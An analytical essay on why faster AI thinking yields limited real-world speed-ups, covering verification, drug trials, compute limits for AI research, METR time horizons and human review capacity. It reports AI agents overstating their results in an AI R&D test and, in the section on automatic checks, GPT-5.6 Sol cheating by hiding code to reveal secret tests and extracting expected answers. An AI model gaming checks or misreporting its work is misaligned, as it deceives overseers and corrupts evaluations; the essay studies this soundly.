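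Across different kinds of work, how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how well models do it. Models have settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, yet they still struggle with charts that a competent designer can produce in an afternoon.

The time people need for a task is not a much better guide to whether a model can do it. In the MIT study, success rates fell by only six or seven percentage points when tasks became ten times as long. Length had a much stronger effect in METR's software tests, so difficulty for people helps somewhat to predict a model's success within a single field. It explains little of the difference between fields, as Brand and Burnham's comparison of three benchmarks illustrates.

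| Benchmark | Average time for a person | Who judges the result | Best score in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and law) | 2 hours | An AI model, using a list of facts | 30% |
| GDPval (documents from 44 occupations) | 7 hours | Experts, comparing it with human work | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index (mostly multimedia) | 29 hours | Experts, comparing it with human work | 4% |

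Ease of checking has a stronger link to success, partly because of how developers train models. They have a model attempt many tasks and reinforce whatever led to success. If a program can recognise success, developers can run millions of attempts. If an expert has to spend 109 minutes grading each attempt, as in GDPval, a million attempts would take about 900 working years to grade.

The second reason is that a model that can test its own output while working can discard failures and try again. This is also why speed helps most with work that is easy to check.

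Rapid improvement at games fits this explanation. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Every run ends in a clear win or loss, but games also have the advantage of fixed rules.

However, some of the link between how easily work can be checked and how well models do it may be an illusion. When work is hard to check, a good result may look no better than a mediocre one, and graders may disagree, so models could be somewhat better at open-ended work than the evidence suggests.

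APEX-Agents also fits the theory poorly. Its results are the easiest of the three to grade, but models scored far lower on it than on GDPval. One possible explanation is that the people who wrote its tasks deliberately made them hard for models and surrounded the relevant files with irrelevant ones. Another is that the grader has the list of correct facts and the agent does not. An easy check helps the agent only if the agent can use it while working.

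The clearest counterexample is a task where the agents had a usable measure of success. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could measure whether their methods improved a model, and they spent thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

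The price of each check probably explains part of this failure. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Checking a thousand proofs at a cent each costs $10, while testing a thousand training methods at $50 each costs $50,000. An agent with $5,000 could test only 100 training methods, which gives it about a 10% chance of finding a good one. Thinking faster would not help it much, because it could still afford only 100 tests.

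The comparison with mathematics isn't entirely fair to the models. Several of the great proofs came from stronger, unreleased systems, and a company can spend millions of dollars on a single famous problem. Owen and Bye's target was also a method good enough for its inventors to publish, and many human researchers with the same budget would have found nothing as good. Still, the test shows that a clear measure of success is not enough. The check also has to use few enough resources to be repeated many times, and the model has to come up with ideas worth checking.

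GDPval is an exception in the other direction, because models do its tasks well even though the documents take a long time to check. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% by beating professionals in 60% of comparisons and tying with them in 14%. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval supplies all the relevant information and asks for a single finished product, with none of the back-and-forth of ordinary work. A clear brief can therefore partly make up for work being hard to check.

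| Kind of work | Quality of the best models in late 2026 | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Proving stated theorems | Very high, including several famous open problems | Easy: Lean checks the proof and people check the statement |
| Programming to a clear specification | High, but lower on long and messy jobs | Fairly easy: tests catch many faults but miss some |
| Finding security flaws | Very high | Easy for the flaw, much harder for the repair |
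| Designing proteins that bind to a target | Promising: about one design in nine worked | Clear answer, but only from a laboratory |
| Inventing AI training methods | Low in the one direct test | Clear answer, but each test is expensive |
| Writing self-contained office documents | High, often level with professionals | Slow: an expert has to read them |
| Planning research and presenting findings | Moderate, below an employee's standard | Hard: it depends on expert judgement |
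| Freelance design and multimedia | Low: about one project in six is good enough | Slow: someone has to open the files and inspect them |
| Controlling robots | Moderate on varied tasks, high on one narrow job | Usually clear, but slow outside a simulation |

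## What stays slow when thinking is fast?

An agent may wait seconds or minutes for its tools during a task, but a whole project may wait months or years for a laboratory result, scarce chips, a busy manager or a regulator. Amdahl's law applies to these longer waits too.

### Physical experiments

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. *AI Meets IPF* gives the time to reach a drug candidate as 13 months, while AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* gives it as 18. Both are well below the industry average of 2.5 to 4 years.

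Testing the drug has taken much longer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators normally require before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that the trial needs 320 patients at about 50 sites and that each patient takes part for 52 weeks.

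The next table combines the company's planned schedule with the earlier dates, starting at the end of 2019, when Insilico identified the protein.

| Stage | Approximate length | Could faster thinking shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the protein and designing the drug | 18 months | Yes |
| Safety tests and first tests in people | 12 months | Slightly |
| Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, and preparing Phase 3 | 50 months | The planning, but not the trial |
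| Enrolling the Phase 3 patients | 26 months | Perhaps, by finding patients sooner |
| Following the last patient for 52 weeks | 12 months | No |
| Analysing the results and applying for approval | 4 months | Yes |
| Regulator's review | 6 months | Only if the regulator works differently |

The whole process takes about 128 months, or nearly 11 years. If a model could do all the work in the two "yes" rows instantly, the process would still take 106 months, which is only 1.2 times as fast. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI speeds up the work before there is a drug candidate, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

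Enrolment is the longest stage of the Phase 3 trial. The plan averages about 12 new patients a month, or one per site every four months. Insilico could add more sites, but that costs money, and other companies want the same patients for their own trials.

AI can make this competition worse by producing more drug candidates. 金融界's *AI制药“快”与“慢”成行业焦点* (2026), a Chinese news report from an industry forum, describes growing pressure on laboratories and clinical researchers for this reason. It also reports that over 90% of drugs that enter clinical trials fail. At that rate, getting ten drugs approved requires testing more than a hundred in trials, however quickly a model designed them.

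### Can fast minds compress decades of biology?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that biology has delays like these but is much more optimistic about the field as a whole. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and can direct laboratory work. He predicts that they could make the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration.

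Amodei claims that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes. He thinks a shortage of talent limits them more than experiments do, because the same few people make them repeatedly and many could have come years earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so copies of an AI model could work on them at the same time.

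Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold acceleration, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum time. A century of progress in one year would require nearly everything to work on the first attempt, including animal experiments and new laboratory equipment.

Amodei argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. If rentosertib had twice the effect, its trial would need 80 patients instead of 320, and at the planned rate would enrol them in 6.5 months instead of 26. Follow-up would still take 52 weeks. Amodei notes that COVID vaccines won approval in nine months, and he thinks a timeline of about a year per drug is realistic for treatments that work very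 well.

The length of a trial matters so much because researchers learn from one generation of treatments how to design the next. A decade has room for two and a half generations if each takes four years, and for ten if each takes one. Running a hundred trials in parallel produces many more drugs, but researchers still wait just as long for the first lessons.

Rentosertib's timetable shows how long one drug takes, not how many discoveries a field can make, so it doesn't refute Amodei. But the evidence for a tenfold acceleration is fairly weak. CRISPR looks like a good idea in hindsight, but in the 1980s it was one of many curious facts about bacteria, and nobody counts the equally promising ideas that led nowhere. COVID vaccines were also unusually easy to test quickly, because infections were so common that a difference between the trial groups soon appeared. A trial of an anti-ageing drug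 would take much longer unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted the later benefit. Amodei hopes that AI will find such signs, along with cell and animal experiments that better predict what happens in people.

More thinking helps even less when the necessary data don't exist. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.

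### Experiments on computers

AI research needs chips to run its experiments, though it doesn't have to wait for patients as medical research does. If a company's researchers suddenly thought 50 times faster, they couldn't run 50 times as many experiments on the same hardware. How much faster would their research go?

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland approach this question by imagining three companies with different workforces but the same total amount of computing.

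| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix for such a company | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

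AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of work by AI researchers 50 times as fast as people. Most readers will expect SlowCorp, with few staff and only a week, to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in size to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should speed up progress in AI methods at least about tenfold, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 20-fold.

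The 50-fold speed is less extreme than it looks because it includes a factor of three for AI researchers working around the clock and a further allowance for better coordination. The speed-up during working hours is therefore at most 17-fold. Combining GPT-5's token counts with Ultrafast speed already gave speed-ups of 2.7-fold to 27-fold on software tasks.

Greenblatt and Lifland also allow for diminishing returns to larger teams. With the exponent λ at 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger one, the extra staff multiply labour by about three in both cases. Combined with the 50-fold difference in time, this gives each company about 150 times the effective labour of the one before, not counting the difference in quality. A 20-fold acceleration is therefore already based on the assumption that most of the extra labour is wasted for lack of computing.

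### Is the step up as large as the step down?

The argument assumes that adding labour helps about as much as removing it hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland themselves give a counterexample. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water would help little. AI companies may have a similar balance between researchers and chips.

Economists often describe two inputs that only partly replace each other with a formula such as

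progress = (½ × labour^(−r) + ½ × computing^(−r))^(−1/r)

Both inputs start at 1. When r is close to 0, a company can fairly easily make up for a shortage of computing with more labour, but this gets harder as r rises. In the next table, labour rises or falls 150-fold while computing stays at 1. The values of r are only illustrative.

| r | Slowdown with 1/150 of the labour | Speed-up with 150 times the labour | Speed-up with unlimited labour |
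|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 12-fold | 12-fold | No limit |
| 0.2 | 22-fold | 6.7-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 44-fold | 3.4-fold | 4-fold |

All three rows are consistent with the intuition that SlowCorp would be at least ten times slower, but their results for AutomatedCorp differ widely. So that intuition narrows the range of plausible results for AutomatedCorp much less than it seems to.

Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the roughly 12 years to 2025, and extra computing stayed useful throughout. That would be surprising if research worked only within a narrow range of labour and computing. They also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than us and have weaker researchers but just as many chips. Our speed would be a huge acceleration for these aliens, and they could use the farming argument to dismiss it. Unless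 we have a specific reason to think returns fall off at exactly our level, we shouldn't dismiss the next step either. I think this is a good reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't support a 20-fold estimate, because the aliens have far more computing per unit of thought than we do.

A reader commenting on *Slow corporations* argues that the historical growth in computing is misleading, because progress is limited by the number of experiments close in size to the largest current models. These models grew along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments may hardly have changed. One reply is that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. Targeting a training run of about 10²⁵ operations might lose a little over four years of progress in methods, which a company moving 20 times as fast could soon recover.

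The reader answers that some discoveries need large models. Researchers probably could not have developed reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, because it was too weak for the methods to show any effect. Another commenter points out that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. But researchers still use many methods invented on much smaller computers, including mixtures of experts, so small experiments do teach them something.

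SlowCorp may also be an unfair comparison. It has 625,000 chips per researcher, and a normal large training run would not finish in its one week. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have developed highly automated experiments and much shorter training runs. Replacing SlowCorp with such a company would make the first step smaller. The commenter who raises this objection doubts anyone can guess how much smaller.

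One commenter objects that a thousand AI research groups might make the same 20 discoveries 50 times over, and thinks a tenfold acceleration is more likely than a 20-fold one. In reply, even if the exponent on the number of workers is a harsh 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to about a fivefold gain in speed, which is small beside the 50-fold gain in speed that each worker already has. The argument therefore depends mostly on how much experiments improve when researchers think about each one for 50 times as long. Another commenter expects the returns to be poor, partly because researchers learn good judgement from the experiments themselves.

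Measurements from 2026 don't settle the matter. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That is a large effect, but AutomatedCorp has replaced all its human researchers. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it thought the model was unlikely to be able to do that. OpenAI expects its overall research progress to grow more slowly than its researchers' output of code and experiments.

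### How long can a model work without help?

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how much work a model can do by itself. METR fits a curve that relates a model's success rate on software, machine-learning and security tasks to the time people needed to complete them. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

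A 12-hour horizon therefore means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert 12 hours. The model might finish that task in one hour, and the horizon doesn't measure how long it can run before someone has to correct it. A 50% success rate is also far too low for unsupervised work. If a model fails at a constant rate as it works through a task and its 50% horizon is 24 hours, its 80% horizon is 7.7 hours and its 98% horizon is only 42 minutes. Real failures are less regular, since a model fails some tasks every time, but the calculation shows how quickly the horizon shrinks when users want a higher success rate.

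Horizons have grown fast. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January, Cotra forecast that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a 24-hour horizon, but by March considered this much too low.

METR's original tasks are too easy to measure the newest models precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves to the data would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

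The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a consistent error in them as large as the differences between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would barely change how long horizons take to double. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so a tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

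AI agents seem to need human help much sooner on ordinary work than on METR's tidy tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data from inside OpenAI with an extrapolation of METR's results. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of 12 minutes for real work. The 26.7 hours is Naam's reconstruction, not a METR measurement, and some tasks in a company's records may have been impossible for anyone. But METR also finds that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test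 does.

### How many people would it take to supervise the copies?

The corrected version of Steinhardt's forecast includes 2,400 fast copies. If each copy can do 24 hours of human-equivalent work before it needs a person, a copy at 5 times human speed would need someone every 4.8 hours, and one at 125 times human speed would need someone every 11.5 minutes. At the higher speed, all the copies together would make about 208 requests a minute. If each request takes ten minutes to review, about 2,100 people would have to be reviewing at any moment. Since the copies work day and night, the organisation would have to employ about 9,100 full-time reviewers.

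The general formula is

reviewers at work = copies × speed × minutes per review ÷ minutes of human-equivalent work between reviews

Speed and the number of copies affect how many reviewers are needed only by changing the total amount of work. The same chips could run 300,000 copies at 5 times human speed. These copies would do five times as much work, so they would need five times as many reviewers, about 10,400 at a time. In both cases, one reviewer supervises as much work as 144 people could do.

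The result depends heavily on how long a copy can work unaided. The middle row below uses four hours, which is roughly what we get from OpenAI's 46% if we assume requests for help come at a constant rate. The last row uses the 12 minutes from Naam's comparison.

| Work between reviews | Interval at 5 times human speed | Interval at 125 times | Reviewers at work for 2,400 fast copies |
|---|---|---|---|
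| 24 hours | 4.8 hours | 11.5 minutes | 2,100 |
| 4 hours | 48 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 12,500 |
| 12 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 5.8 seconds | 250,000 |

The last row is too pessimistic, because nobody would spend 10 minutes reviewing 12 minutes of work. Still, an organisation whose models need help that often could not supervise thousands of fast copies by ordinary means.

Waiting also reduces a fast copy's average speed by a larger proportion than a slow copy's. The figure of 2,100 reviewers assumes that each copy has other work to do during a review. Without other work, a copy at 125 times human speed works for 11.5 minutes and then waits for 10, which reduces its average to 67 times human speed. A copy at 5 times human speed loses only about 3% of its speed. If a review takes an hour, the fast copy's average falls to 20 times human speed, and even an infinitely fast model could not average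 more than 24 times human speed.

Better models reduce the need for human time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. If review times fell in the same proportion, the number of reviewers needed would drop from 2,100 to about 1,150. But reviews might take longer if the remaining mistakes are harder to find.

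### What automatic checks miss

If a program could settle nine out of ten requests, people would handle only 21 a minute, which would take about 210 reviewers. In mathematics, where Lean can check each proof, a program could settle an even larger share.

The saving is real only if the program accepts the right work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in a well-known coding benchmark. They objected to poor code quality or broken project conventions, which the tests did not cover. If half of the automatically approved work in the example had similar faults, the copies would produce about 94 faulty pieces a minute. Newer models probably write better code than those in the study, but the tests would still not check for these faults.

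A model can also learn to satisfy the check instead of doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR could not give a reliable time horizon because the result depended heavily on how it counted such attempts. A very fast model can try more of these tricks between human inspections.

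Organisations can have people inspect a random sample of the approved work. Suppose reviewers inspect one piece in 20 and the copies make a serious mistake in one piece in 1,000. At 208 pieces a minute, the first mistake would turn up in the sample after about 96 minutes on average, and by then the copies would have made about 20 serious mistakes. That may be acceptable for internal reports but not for bank payments.

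Some work has no good automatic check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Reviewing work like this takes significant time, because deciding whether a research idea is worth pursuing is a large part of the research.

### Customers, regulators and institutions

Even finished, correct work has no effect until somebody uses it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' abilities. They argue this even though they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research.

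Organisations might greatly limit how much time a fast model saves. Suppose a bank needs a year to replace its loan system: three months to write the software and nine to test it with real accounts, satisfy the regulator and train the staff. A model that writes the software in an hour shortens the project to nine months. To save more time, the bank has to change how it makes decisions, and the people who could make that change are often the ones whose jobs it would affect.

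Amodei makes a similar point with nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked technically but had much less impact than they could have had because of regulation or public fears. He considers medicine a partial exception because doctors and patients generally use new drugs once regulators approve them.

A firm that uses the labour internally avoids much of this delay. An AI company can use a better training method without first persuading customers to buy it, and staff who ask for a faster chip program can install it the same day. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents many times over within months. By September 2026 OpenAI considered its goal of an automated "research intern" met, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A criminal group that uses models to break into computers also needs nobody's approval, while its victims may need weeks to test and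 install fixes.

Using AI internally works best when the firm can also use the resulting product itself. An AI company can do this with better AI methods, at least until it runs short of chips or electricity, which it has to get from other companies. Insilico used AI in its own laboratories and found a drug candidate unusually quickly, but a drug isn't something the firm can use itself, and it then needed hospitals, patients and a regulator. Even within an AI company, people still decide whether to release a model.

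Institutions can use faster models too, so their present delays aren't fixed. Amodei expects AI to help redesign clinical trials, for example. A regulator could also have models check every calculation in rentosertib's application and perhaps finish its six-month review much sooner. It would first have to decide how far to trust the models' checks, and it would be cautious, because approving a harmful drug is much worse than approving a good one a few months late.
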